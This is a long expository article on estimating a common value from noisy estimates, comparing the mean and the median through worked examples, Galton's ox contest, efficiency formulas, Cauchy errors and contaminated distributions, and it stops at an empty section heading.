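# Recovering a common value from noisy independent estimates: the mean, the median, and when each fails

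## What is being estimated, and what do the mean and the median do with the estimates?

People and instruments often give different estimates of the same unknown number, such as the weight of an animal, next year's inflation or the position of a star. The two most common ways to combine the estimates into one value are the mean, which is their sum divided by how many there are, and the median, which is the middle estimate when they are sorted. Statisticians call this problem estimating a "location". Outside statistics, people call it the "wisdom of crowds", after the observation that a group's combined answer is often better than the answers of most of its members.

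*The shock of the mean* (2018), by a reader of the statistics magazine Significance, points out that scholars frowned on combining observations, especially before the middle of the 1700s. Astronomers often had to combine their observations anyway, which led them to think about measurement errors.

### Estimates and their errors

Write θ (theta) for the true value, the single number that all the estimates are about, and n for the number of estimates. The model is short:

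estimate = θ + error

If θ is 100 and an instrument shows 103, its error is +3. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the official international vocabulary of measurement, likewise defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. It distinguishes errors from mistakes, so a careful reading on a good instrument still has an error. It also notes that the error is unknown when the true value is unknown. This is usually the case, so any rule for combining estimates has to work from the estimates alone.

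Bias is the part of the error that averaging repeated estimates doesn't remove. The variance, σ², measures how widely the errors spread, as the average squared distance of the errors from their own average. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is in the same units as the estimates. An instrument that errs by +3 half the time and by −3 the other half has no bias, a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. A bathroom scale that always shows exactly 2 kg too much has a bias of +2 kg and a standard deviation of zero.

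Two errors are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. Two visitors to a fair who guess a weight without conferring may make nearly independent errors. If the second visitor copies the first one's guess, the second estimate adds no information about the weight.

The distribution of the errors also has a shape, such as the symmetric bell of the normal curve. Under a normal curve with σ = 10 and no bias, about two errors in three are smaller than 10, and only about one in 370 is larger than 30. Errors are heavy-tailed when very large ones turn up far more often than under a normal curve. An extreme case in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, is a sample of 10,000 random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve under which half of all values fall between −1 and 1. The sample ran from about −29,000 to about 89,000, whereas 10,000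 numbers from a normal curve with σ = 1 would almost never include one beyond ±5. Errors are skewed when they reach further on one side of the truth than on the other. People who guess how many sweets are in a jar of 500 can be at most 500 too low but can easily be 2,000 too high.

### Distances and sides

Suppose θ is 100 and seven people estimate it at 94, 96, 98, 99, 101, 103 and 123. The estimates add up to 714, so their mean is 102. The median is the fourth in order, 99, with three estimates on each side. (When n is even there are two middle estimates, and the usual convention is to take the mean of those two.)

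The mean and the median both pick the value closest to the estimates as a whole, but they measure closeness differently. The mean minimizes the sum of the squared distances to the seven estimates, while the median minimizes the sum of the absolute distances.

| Candidate value | Sum of squared distances | Sum of absolute distances |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 680 | 40 |
| 99 (median) | 631 | **39** |
| 100 | 596 | 40 |
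| 101 | 575 | 41 |
| 102 (mean) | **568** | 44 |
| 103 | 575 | 47 |

The right-hand column is lowest at the median because the effect of each step depends only on how many estimates lie on each side. Moving the candidate from 99 to 100 takes it one unit further from four estimates (94, 96, 98 and 99) and one unit closer to the other three, so the total rises by one. Moving it down to 98 also takes it further from four estimates and closer to three, so the total rises again.

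The distances from the mean to the estimates below it add up to the same total as the distances to those above it. The five estimates below 102 lie 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 away, 22 in all, and the two above lie 1 and 21 away, also 22. Because these totals cancel, the sum of squared distances from any candidate c is 568 + 7(c − 102)², which is smallest when c is 102. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) treats the mean and the median as members of one family, in which each rule minimises the sum of the distances raised to some power. Power 2 gives the mean, and power 1 gives the median when n is odd.

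The mean depends on how far away each estimate is, and the median only on which side each estimate is on. Replacing 123 with 130 raises the mean to 103 but leaves the median at 99, where it would stay even if the seventh person had said a million. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with a giant, whose height has no more influence on the median height of a group of men than that of any man just taller than the median. The median does react to changes near the middle, sometimes more sharply than the mean. Replacing 98 with 100 moves one estimate to the other side of the median, which rises from 99 to 100, while the mean rises by only 2/7, about 0.3.

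Nearly all the differences between the mean and the median arise because the mean uses the distances between estimates, while the median uses only their order. When the errors are normally distributed, those distances carry useful information, so the mean is more accurate. When a few estimates are wild, their distances pull the mean away from the true value. When the errors are skewed, the mean and median settle on different values, however many estimates there are. In NIST's samples of 10,000, the mean and median were 0.005 and −0.010 for the normal distribution, and 1.001 and 0.684 for the exponential distribution, which is skewed.

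The mean can give a different answer if the estimates are first converted to another scale. Suppose three people estimate the side of a square field at 10, 20 and 60 metres. The median side is 20 metres, which gives an area of 400 square metres, and the median is still 400 if each person works out the area first (100, 400 and 3,600). The mean side is 30 metres, which gives 900 square metres, but the mean of the three areas is about 1,367. Squaring keeps the estimates in the same order but changes their relative distances. Dietrich and List give the example of earthquake severity, where averaging experts' estimates means little if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't cause this problem, because it stretches all distances equally. The median needs only an order, so it also works on answers such as "unlikely" and "very likely",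 which can't be added.

The median is always closer to θ than about half the estimates are, whatever their errors look like, because about half of them lie on each side of it. If θ lies above the median, every estimate below the median is further from θ than the median is, and the same reasoning applies when θ lies below. The mean has no such guarantee. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, found that it beat most of the individual forecasters in only 67 percent of the contests they studied. The median can still be far from θ if the estimates are poor.

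### Galton's ox

The best-known test of the two rules comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Francis Galton (1907) analysed the guesses in *Vox populi*. He thought the fee had kept out practical jokers. After discarding 13 defective or illegible cards, he ranked the remaining 787 estimates. Their median was 1207 lb, 0.8 percent above the true weight of 1198 lb, and he called this result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment than might have been expected".

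Galton's published figures, 1207 lb for the median and 1198 lb for the ox, are each off by a pound. The economist Kenneth Wallis found the organiser's letter in Galton's papers (*Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, 2014). It gives the ox's weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1120 + 56 + 21 = 1197 lb. The median, the 394th of 787 estimates, was 1208 lb. Galton's handwritten draft has the correct median and the correct gap of 11 lb, but he had miscopied the ox's weight as 1198. Before publication he noticed that the figures did not add up, and he changed the median to 1207 instead of changing the weight to 1197. Dietrich and List (2026) still repeat the published figures.

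The mean of the 787 estimates was 1197 lb, exactly the weight of the ox.

Galton had left the mean out of his article, and readers asked for it. The physicist Oliver Lodge wrote to him for the average of all the votes, according to the archive record Wellcome Collection's *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph* (1907). R. H. Hooker wrote to *Nature*, which had printed the article. Working only from Galton's published table, he put the mean at about 1196 lb, much closer to the reported weight than the median was. Hooker accepted that the median is useful where one or two cranks might have undue weight among a few opinions. But he doubted that this was such a case, because cattle dealers buy and sell by eye and their living depends on judging well. He also suggested that guesses might be biased, since a butcher who has spent years buying on the safe side may guess low out of habit, and a farmer used to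 selling may guess high.

Galton (1907), in *Ballot box*, replied that Hooker had missed his main point, which was about voting, and that he did not want to enter the technical dispute over the mean and the median. He argued that if people vote on a number, the verdict has to be the median, because a majority will reject any other figure as too high or too low. A few weeks earlier, he had objected that using the average when a jury fixes damages or a council fixes a grant gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". His biographer Karl Pearson quotes the phrase with approval in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

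The phrase describes the mean exactly. In the list of seven, the person who said 123 was 23 too high, which raised the mean by 23/7, or about 3.3. Someone 46 too high would have raised it by twice as much. Galton adds in his reply that removing any one value shifts the median by only half a place, but may change the mean a great deal in a short series. Without the 123, the median of the list falls from 99 to 98.5 and the mean from 102 to 98.5.

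Galton and Hooker were answering different questions. Galton showed which figure a majority could not vote down, and his argument would hold even if the whole crowd were wrong about the ox. Hooker asked which figure was closer to the true weight, and for this ox he was right that it was the mean. In his reply, Galton confirmed that the mean was 1197 lb but, as Wallis notes, did not mention that it was closer than his median.

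### Why one contest settles nothing

The Plymouth result doesn't show that the mean is the better rule, because an exact hit is partly luck. One competitor also guessed 1197, and nobody would prefer that person's next guess to the median of 787 guesses. Galton's estimates were also far from the textbook case. By Wallis's account, they were skewed, with larger misses on the low side, and had fatter tails than the normal curve. They may not have been independent either. F. H. Perry-Coste, whose letter appeared beside Galton's reply, wrote that many entrants in such competitions were butchers and farmers who competed often and compared notes afterwards.

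Other contests have gone less well. In 2015 the US broadcaster NPR asked its online audience to guess the weight of a cow named Penelope. According to NPR's *17,205 People Guessed The Weight Of A Cow. Here's How They Did* (2015), the mean guess was 1,287 lb, about 5 percent below her actual weight of 1,355 lb, although the crowd was more than twenty times the size of Galton's. The guesses clustered around 900 lb and 1,300 lb, and people who said they had worked with cattle did slightly worse than the crowd as a whole. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari suspect that much of the reputation of the wisdom of crowds comes from selective attention. They cite three classroom-style tests in which the mean missed by 16.5 percent for sweets in a jar, 1.8 percent for the length of a paper strip and 28.4 percent for the pages in a book.

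Their own study used 15,455 contests instead of one. It drew on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have predicted figures such as unemployment and output every quarter since 1968, and compared the mean and the median of each set of forecasts with what happened. The median came closer in 50.4 percent of the contests. If the contests were independent, a lead that small would often arise by chance, and because one recession can spoil many forecasts at once, the evidence is even weaker. The average error was 20 percent for the mean and 19 percent for the median. The exceptions are more informative than these averages. In some contests the mean was badly off while the median was close, because a few forecasters had given extreme values.

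## How accurate is the combined value when the errors are well behaved?

Probability theory can show how accurate the mean and the median are when the errors are simple enough. Forecasting contests can't, because real forecasts mix many kinds of error. If the errors are independent and unbiased, have the same standard deviation σ, and are equally likely to fall on either side of θ, the mean approaches θ as n grows. So does the median, provided that some estimates fall close to θ. Which of the two is closer depends on the shape of the error distribution.

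### The variance of the mean

The sum of n estimates is nθ plus the sum of their errors, so their mean is θ plus the average error. The accuracy of the mean therefore depends on how large the sum of the errors tends to be.

Start with two errors, e₁ and e₂. The square of their sum is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

Each square averages σ². If the errors are independent, the product e₁e₂ averages zero, because e₂ is zero on average whatever value e₁ takes. The squared sum therefore averages 2σ². With n errors there are n squares and n(n − 1) products, and the products all average zero, so the squared sum averages nσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by n, and so divides its square by n²:

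variance of the mean = nσ²/n² = σ²/n

The earlier instrument, which errs by +3 or −3, has an error variance of 9. The errors of two independent readings are both +3 a quarter of the time, both −3 a quarter of the time, and cancel the rest of the time. The error of their mean is therefore +3, −3, 0 or 0 with equal probability, and its variance is (9 + 9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4.5, matching the formula's 9/2. If the second reading is a copy of the first, the product e₁e₂ is always 9, so the variance of the mean stays at 9.

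Independence matters more as n grows, because the products increasingly outnumber the squares. With 100 estimates, there are 100 squares and 9,900 products. If the products averaged just 1 percent of σ² instead of zero, the variance of the mean would nearly double.

The derivation also works when the estimates have different standard deviations. Louati (2025), in *Performance of the empirical median for location estimation in heteroscedastic settings*, gives the variance of the mean in this case as the sum of the individual variances divided by n². Suppose nine estimates have a standard deviation of 10 and a tenth has one of 100. The variances add up to 900 + 10,000 = 10,900, so the mean has a variance of 109 and a standard error of 10.4. Any one of the nine good estimates, used alone, would be slightly more accurate than the mean of all ten.

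When all the estimates have the same σ, equal weights give the weighted average with the lowest variance. If the weights add up to 1, the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and that sum is smallest when the weights are equal. For two estimates, a 50/50 split gives 0.5σ² and a 70/30 split gives 0.58σ². Statisticians call the mean the best linear unbiased estimator for this reason, and *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (Orenstein, 2019) lists this property among the reasons for its popularity. The property doesn't establish how the mean compares with the median, because the median's weights aren't fixed in advance and all the weight goes to whichever estimate turns out to be in the middle.

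### The square-root rule

The standard error of the mean is the square root of its variance, σ/√n. With σ = 10, it is 10 for one estimate, 5 for four, 2 for 25, 1 for 100 and 0.5 for 400. Halving it takes four times as many estimates, and gaining one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Each additional estimate therefore reduces the standard error by less than the one before. The second cuts it from 10 to 7.1, while the hundred-and-first cuts it from 1 to 0.995.

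The standard error gives the typical size of the mean's error, but how often the error exceeds a given amount also depends on the shape of its distribution. If the individual errors are normal, the error of the mean is exactly normal for every n. For other shapes, by the central limit theorem, it becomes closer to normal as n grows, as long as σ is finite. When the error of the mean is normal or close to it, with σ = 10 and n = 100, the mean is within about 2 of θ in 95 percent of cases.

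Fabric's *Sampling Distributions of the Sample Mean and Sample Median*, study notes on a statistics course at Texas A&M University, describes a classroom demonstration with 500 pennies. The pennies' ages are strongly skewed, with a mean of 12.0 years, a standard deviation of 9.3 and a maximum of 40. Histograms of 10,000 sample means became narrower and more symmetric as the sample size grew from 5 to 10 to 20. The standard error formula gives 4.15 years for samples of 5 and 2.08 for samples of 20, so quadrupling the sample size halves the standard error.

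A larger crowd reduces only the part of the error that differs from one estimate to the next. NPR's 17,205 guessers underestimated the weight of a cow named Penelope by an average of 68 lb. Even if single guesses had a standard deviation of 500 lb, the standard error of their mean would be 500/√17,205, or about 3.8 lb, and the miss would be nearly 18 standard errors. Chance cannot explain a miss that large, so the guesses must have shared an error, which averaging does not remove.

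### Counting sides

We can assess the median's accuracy by counting estimates, but not by the squares-and-products argument, because the median isn't a sum. We call an estimate close if it lies within a chosen distance t of θ. At least half of the estimates always lie at or above the median, so if the median exceeds θ + t, at least half of the estimates do too. Similarly, if the median is below θ − t, so are at least half of the estimates. The median is therefore close whenever more than half of the estimates are close.

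Now suppose that each estimate is close with probability p, where p is above 1/2, and that the estimates are independent. About np of them will be close, and the median can miss only if the number of close ones drops to n/2 or fewer. That is a shortfall of p − 1/2 in the share of close estimates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about repeated independent trials, limits how often this happens: the share of successes in n trials falls short of its expected value by d or more with probability at most exp(−2nd²). Putting d = p − 1/2 gives

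probability that the median misses by more than t ≤ exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²)

When p = 0.6, so that four estimates in ten are not close, the bound is exp(−2), or 13.5 percent, for n = 100. It falls to 0.03 percent for n = 400 and about two in a billion for n = 1,000. The actual chance is lower than the bound. For n = 100, the chance that 50 or fewer estimates are close is about 2.7 percent.

The bound contains no σ, because an estimate far outside the range counts as one miss, the same as an estimate just outside it. Computer scientists use this when a randomised algorithm gives a good answer only, say, 60 percent of the time. They run it many times and take the median of the answers, and the chance of a bad result falls exponentially with the number of runs.

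### When most of the estimates miss

The requirement that p exceed 1/2 severely limits the bound. If the errors are normal with σ = 10, half of the estimates lie within 6.7 of θ. For any smaller t, p is below 1/2 and the bound does not apply, even with a million estimates.

The argument is too pessimistic because it allows for all the misses falling on the same side. When errors fall equally on both sides of θ, the misses above and the misses below largely cancel in the count. Suppose that an estimate is close with probability p, split evenly between the two sides. Half of all estimates fall above θ on average, and p/2 of them are close, so an estimate exceeds θ + t with probability 1/2 − p/2. The median exceeds θ + t only if the share of estimates up there rises to 1/2, which is p/2 more than expected. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to exp(−2n(p/2)²), or exp(−np²/2). The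 same limit applies below θ − t, so

probability that the median misses by more than t ≤ 2 exp(−np²/2)

This holds for any p above zero. Suppose only one estimate in ten is close. With n = 100, the formula's upper bound on the probability that the median misses is above 1, which is uninformative. With n = 1,000 the bound is 1.3 percent, and with n = 2,000 it is less than 0.01 percent.

For example, with n = 1,000, about 450 estimates lie too high, about 450 too low and about 100 close to θ. The median lands too high only if at least 500 estimates do. The number of high estimates has a standard deviation of about 16, so 500 is more than three standard deviations above the expected 450.

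The number of estimates needed grows in proportion to 1/p². Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 1,060 estimates when p = 0.1 and about 106,000 when p = 0.01.

Louati uses the same count of sides to prove a more general result, in which each estimate may have its own unknown σ. The result holds if θ is the median of each estimate's distribution and each estimate has a probability roughly proportional to t/σ of landing close to θ on either side. The errors need not be symmetric, and their variance may be infinite. If the errors are so lopsided that θ isn't the median of the estimates' distributions, a small p is not enough, and the median converges to some other value.

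For the median to be accurate, individual readings must have some probability of falling close to θ. The instrument that errs by exactly +3 or −3 never gives a reading closer to θ than 3, so the median of 101 or 1,001 of its readings is always off by exactly 3. The mean's standard error still falls with more readings, from 3/√101, or 0.3, for 101 readings to 0.09 for 1,001.

### Why the density at the centre decides

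For large n, the median's typical error has a simple formula that depends on the density f(θ), the height of the estimates' distribution curve at the true value θ. A short interval of length d around θ contains a share of about d × f(θ) of the estimates, so on average there are about n × f(θ) estimates per unit of length near θ.

Each estimate is as likely to fall below θ as above it, so the number below θ behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses. It averages n/2 and has a standard deviation of √n/2. With 100 estimates, about 50 fall below θ, give or take 5. If 55 do, the middle of the list isn't at θ but about five estimates further down. The distance this covers depends on how densely the estimates lie there. Dividing the typical surplus by the number of estimates per unit gives the standard error of the median:

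(√n/2) / (n f(θ)) = 1/(2√n f(θ))

Squaring this gives its variance, 1/(4n f(θ)²).

For normal errors with σ = 10, the density at the centre is 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.0399, so with n = 100 there are about four estimates per unit near θ. The number of estimates above θ has a standard deviation of five. A surplus of five moves the median by about 5/4, so the median's standard error is about 1.25.

When more estimates fall on one side of θ than the other, the median shifts toward that side. The same surplus shifts it farther when the estimates near θ are sparse than when they are close together. The formula fails when there are no estimates near θ, as with the ±3 instrument.

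The formula also agrees with the exponential bound. For small t, the probability p that a single estimate falls within t of θ is about 2t × f(θ), so the bound 2 exp(−np²/2) becomes approximately 2 exp(−2n f(θ)² t²). The tails of a normal curve with variance 1/(4n f(θ)²) fall off with the same exponent.

### The median against the mean

Both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, so their ratio doesn't depend on n once n is large. This ratio, the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the median, is the median's efficiency:

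efficiency = (σ²/n) / (1/(4n f(θ)²)) = 4σ² f(θ)²

For normal errors, the median's efficiency relative to the mean is 2/π, or about 0.637. With σ = 10 and n = 100, the standard error is 1.00 for the mean and about 1.25 for the median. It takes the median of about 157 estimates to match the accuracy of the mean of 100.

The table applies the large-n formulas to six error distributions, all with σ = 10 and n = 100, so the standard error of the mean is 1.00 in every row. The efficiencies for uniform, normal, logistic and Student t errors come from Fabric's notes, and the figure for Laplace errors comes from Orenstein.

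| Distribution of the errors | Estimates per unit near θ | Standard error of the median | Efficiency of the median | Estimates the median needs to match the mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.9 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 300 |
| Normal | 4.0 | 1.25 | 0.637 | 157 |
| Logistic | 4.5 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 122 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 4.9 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 104 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 6.4 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 62 |
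| Laplace | 7.1 | 0.71 | 2 | 50 |

Uniform errors are equally likely anywhere within a fixed range, here −17.3 to +17.3. The logistic curve is a bell with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The Laplace curve has a sharp peak at the centre and falls away exponentially on both sides. The Student t curves are symmetric bells whose shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom. When it is low the tails are heavy, and as it rises the curve approaches the normal. For Student t errors, the mean and the median are equally accurate at 4.68 degrees of freedom, according to the article *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median*, and below that the median is better. At 1 degree of freedom the curve is the Cauchy distribution, whose σ is infinite, and the mean doesn't converge as more estimates are added.

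The uniform distribution, the worst row for the median, also gives the median its lowest efficiency relative to the mean among all symmetric errors whose curve has a single peak. Noether (1958), in *The Efficiency of Some Distribution-Free Tests*, credits Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann with proving this for the sign test relative to the t-test, which has the same efficiency ratio. The sign test counts how many observations lie on each side of a proposed value of θ, while the t-test uses the mean.

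A symmetric curve with one peak is nowhere higher than at its centre, θ. For a given height f(θ), σ is therefore smallest when the curve is flat with a width of 1/f(θ), because this puts all the probability as close to θ as that height permits. The flat curve has a variance of 1/(12 f(θ)²), and any other such curve with the same central height has a larger variance, so 4σ² f(θ)² is at least 4/12, or 1/3.

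The median's efficiency relative to the mean has no upper limit. As the degrees of freedom of a Student t curve fall towards 2, σ² grows without bound while the height at the centre hardly changes, so the efficiency grows without bound as well. With symmetric, single-peaked errors and many estimates, the median therefore needs at most three times as many estimates as the mean to be equally accurate, but there is no limit to how many times more the mean can need.

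For a given σ, whether the median is more accurate than the mean depends on the density of errors at the centre, not on how heavy the tails are. The two usually go together, because if a few large errors account for much of σ, the remaining errors must be small, which raises the density at the centre. But an instrument could err by +3 or −3 in 99 readings out of 100 and by +100 or −100 in the other one. Its errors have heavy tails and a standard deviation of 10.4, but none are near zero. The mean of 10,000 readings has a standard error of 0.10, while the median is still off by 3.

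Efficiency can also exaggerate the difference between the mean and the median. Noether points out that, for tests, efficiency is the right measure when planning how many observations to collect but matters much less once they are collected. The same is true of estimates. An efficiency of 0.637 means that the median needs 57 percent more estimates to match the mean's accuracy. But once you have 100 normal estimates, each with a standard deviation of 10, using the median raises the standard error by only 25 percent, from 1.00 to 1.25. Either rule removes most of the error. The percentage gap is smaller still for a handful of normal estimates.

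### From Laplace to Fisher

The condition for preferring the median dates back to February 1818, when Laplace studied the errors of land surveys in *Deuxième supplément. Application du calcul des probabilités aux opérations géodésiques*. These surveys calculated long distances from chains of measured triangles. Laplace compared two ways of combining observations. The one he called the most advantageous method amounts to taking the mean when all the observations are of one number. The other, the "method of situation", amounts to taking the median.

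Laplace also worked by counting sides. He multiplied together the probabilities that each of the other errors falls on the correct side of the middle one, and found that the result approaches a normal curve as n grows. He concluded that the method of situation is preferable when

[φ(0)/k]² > k/k″

where φ is the law of the errors, k is its integral over the positive errors, and k″ is the integral of x²φ(x) over the same range. In modern terms φ(0)/k is 2f(θ) and k″/k is σ², so his condition is 4σ² f(θ)² > 1. This is the dividing line in the table between the t distributions with 5 and 3 degrees of freedom. For normal errors, with φ(x) written as exp(−hx²), he obtained 4h/π on the left and 2h on the right. Their ratio is 2/π, or 0.637, and he chose the most advantageous method.

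Laplace then asked whether combining the mean and the median could give a better estimate than either alone. In general it can, by moving the mean a little toward the median. But the size of this correction depends on the law of the errors, and Laplace judged it impractical because observers don't know that law. Later statisticians addressed this problem by estimating the shape of the errors from the data. Laplace thought it remarkable that the correction is exactly zero under the normal law, so knowing the median as well as the mean doesn't improve the estimate.

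Few people followed up this comparison in the next hundred years. The statistician Stephen Portnoy, who wrote the letter to Significance about the history of the mean, argues that the mean became standard because least squares was easy to calculate and Gauss had endorsed it. In 1823 Gauss acknowledged that measuring errors by their squares was arbitrary, but he considered Laplace's use of absolute errors no less arbitrary and defended his own choice for its "wonderful simplicity and generality".

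Sufficiency, an idea from the statistician Ronald Fisher, explains Laplace's zero correction. According to Stigler (2007), in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, Fisher discovered it in 1918 while working on estimates of the normal standard deviation, and published it in 1920. A combined value is sufficient if, once it is known, the individual estimates contain no further information about θ. For normal errors with a known σ, the mean is sufficient. The probability of a set of normal estimates depends on θ only through the sum of their squared distances from θ. For the earlier list of seven estimates, that sum is 568 + 7(θ − 102)². The 568 is the same for every θ, so the estimates provide information about θ only through their mean, 102.

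Stigler reconstructs the short argument by which Fisher showed in 1922 that a sufficient value is also the most accurate. Let T be sufficient, let S be any other combined value, and suppose that for large n both are normal around θ with standard errors σ_T and σ_S and correlation ρ. For a pair of normal quantities, the average of S when T has the value t is

θ + ρ(σ_S/σ_T)(t − θ)

Because T is sufficient, this average cannot depend on θ. That requires ρσ_S/σ_T = 1, so σ_T = ρσ_S. A correlation can't exceed 1, so σ_T is never larger than σ_S.

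If T is the mean and S is the median of normal estimates, the argument also gives their correlation, 1.00/1.25, or 0.80. The median then equals the mean plus noise that doesn't depend on θ. For σ = 10 and n = 100, the mean has a variance of 1 and the noise adds 0.57. The noise sometimes moves the median towards θ, so for large n the median is closer to θ than the mean in about 38 percent of cases, even though the mean is more accurate on average.

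By 1925 Fisher had made efficiency his starting point. He called a combined value efficient if no other has a smaller limit for n times its variance as n, the number of estimates, grows. He had also realised by then that a single sufficient value, one that holds all the information in the estimates, doesn't always exist. Stigler suspects he learned this from Cauchy errors, for which there is no such value.

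## What happens when some estimates are wildly wrong?

The Soviet physicist Yakov Zeldovich once explained the advantage of the median with a story about three friends comparing their badly made watches. One watch shows 1:00, another 1:05, and the third 5:00. Zeldovich advised taking the median, 1:05. The mean is about 2:22, more than an hour away from every watch. Gott, Vogeley and colleagues report in *Median Statistics, H0, and the Accelerating Universe* that he made the remark at an astronomy meeting in Tallinn, after Gott had used medians to describe groups of galaxies.

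The variance formulas for normal errors fit this case poorly. A watch that is four hours off probably has a different fault from one that is five minutes off, and a single σ for both doesn't describe either kind of error well.

### How many bad values it takes

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of estimates that must go bad before the combined value can end up arbitrarily far off. For the mean, one bad estimate is enough, because moving one of n estimates by 1,000n moves the mean by 1,000. One estimate is a share of 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so statisticians give the mean a breakdown point of 0.

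The median's breakdown point is one half. As long as most of the estimates are sound, the median stays within the range of the sound ones. If a fault changes each of the lowest three values in the earlier list of seven estimates (94, 96, 98, 99, 101, 103 and 123) to a million, the median rises from 99 to 123. That is a poor estimate of 100, but it is still one of the four untouched values. If a fourth estimate also becomes a million, the median becomes a million.

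No reasonable rule has a higher breakdown point than the median. Suppose half the estimates in a long list are 100 and the other half are 1,000,100. Either half could be the bad one, and any single combined value is at least 500,000 away from one of them. Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, states the result for all rules whose answer rises by a when every estimate rises by a. This condition excludes rules such as always answering 7, which no bad data can move. She also warns that the breakdown point is a very rough measure. It shows when the median can fail completely, but not how far off it is when 10 or 40 percent of the estimates are bad.

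### Errors for which averaging does nothing

Some error distributions regularly produce wild values even when no instrument is faulty. The Cauchy distribution produces so many that the mean of a million estimates is no more accurate than a single estimate.

The proof uses the characteristic function of a distribution, which is the average of exp(itX) over all the values X that an estimate can take, written as a function of t. It determines the distribution completely, so two quantities with the same characteristic function have the same distribution. For a Cauchy estimate centred on θ, with half of its errors between −1 and 1, the function is

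φ(t) = exp(iθt − |t|)

For the mean of n estimates, exp(it × mean) is a product of n factors, one for each estimate, with t/n in place of t. When the estimates are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. The characteristic function of the mean is therefore

[φ(t/n)]ⁿ = [exp(iθt/n − |t|/n)]ⁿ = exp(iθt − |t|) = φ(t)

This is the function we started with, so the mean has exactly the same distribution as one estimate. For normal errors, the characteristic function contains σ²t²/2 instead of |t|. Replacing t by t/n divides this term by n², and multiplying by n leaves it divided by n, so the variance of the mean is σ²/n.

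Averaging more estimates does not help when the errors are Cauchy. Among n such errors, the expected number larger than n in either direction is about 2/π, or 0.64, whatever n is, and each one moves the mean by more than 1. A larger sample gives each error less weight, but it also tends to include larger errors, and the two effects cancel.

The median still becomes more accurate as the number of Cauchy-distributed estimates grows. The standard Cauchy curve has a height of 1/π at its centre, so the formula 1/(2√n f(θ)) gives the median a standard error of about π/(2√n) for large n. That is 0.16 for 101 estimates and 0.016 for 10,000.

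Gott and colleagues drew 101 random values from a Cauchy distribution centred on 5. The mean was 9.58 and the median 4.82. One value, 552.57, raised the mean by 5.4, and the mean of the other 100 was about 4.15. The usual standard error formula gave 95 percent limits of −0.32 and 19.48 for the mean. For the median, they used only the ranks of the values. By the earlier coin-toss argument, usually between about 40 and 60 of the 101 values fall below the true median, so the values at roughly those ranks enclose it. This gave limits of 4.41 and 5.11.

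Rare extreme values can greatly shift the true mean without appearing in the sample. In a parable that Gott and colleagues adapted from an earlier paper, someone weighs a million penguins and finds that their weights follow a perfect normal curve with a mean of 100 lb and a standard deviation of 10 lb. The usual formula puts the true mean between 99.98 and 100.02 lb. But if one penguin in a million weighs 100 million lb, the true mean is 200 lb, and a sample of a million has about a 37 percent chance of containing none of these giants. The giants raise the true median by only about 0.0000125 lb.

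Gott and colleagues also applied Zeldovich's advice to the dispute over the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. Reputable astronomers had published values that differed by several times their stated errors. A catalogue from June 1999 held 331 estimates, ranging from 24 to about 500 kilometers per second per megaparsec. The median was 67, with 95 percent limits of about 65 and 69, accounting for chance alone. They thought that systematic errors, which counting ranks can't detect, might add another 5 in either direction.

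### One estimate in ten with three times the spread

Errors much less extreme than Cauchy errors can also remove the mean's advantage. In 1960 John Tukey surveyed "contaminated" distributions, in which most estimates are sound and a small fraction comes from a worse source. In the best-known example, all the errors are normal and centred on zero, but one estimate in ten has three times the standard deviation of the rest.

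Let σ be the standard deviation of the sound estimates, ε the share of bad ones and k the factor by which their spread is larger. The variance of the mixture is σ²(1 − ε + εk²). Its density at the centre is 1 − ε + ε/k times that of the sound normal curve. Putting both into the earlier formula for the median's efficiency gives

efficiency = (2/π)(1 − ε + εk²)(1 − ε + ε/k)²

With ε = 0.1 and k = 3, the variance is 1.8σ², and half of it comes from the bad tenth of the estimates. The density at the center falls only to 93 percent of its value without bad estimates. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is 0.637 × 1.8 × 0.871 = 0.998, so the two are about equally accurate. The table applies the formula to other shares of bad estimates, with σ = 10, k = 3 and n = 100.

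| Share of estimates with three times the spread | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the median | Efficiency of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 1.18 | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.24 |

A mixture like this is hard to recognise in a small sample. With one bad estimate in ten, only about 3.4 percent of errors exceed 3σ, so about half of samples of 20 contain no error that large. Finding no outliers among 20 estimates is therefore only weak evidence that the mean is the better choice.

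The worse the bad estimates are, the fewer of them it takes for the median to beat the mean. The consultant John D. Cook plots the case where one estimate in a hundred is bad, and finds that the median wins once the bad estimate's standard deviation is more than about eight times that of the others. When 40 percent of the estimates have ten times the standard deviation of the rest, the median is more than ten times as efficient as the mean.

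### When the bad values are all on one side

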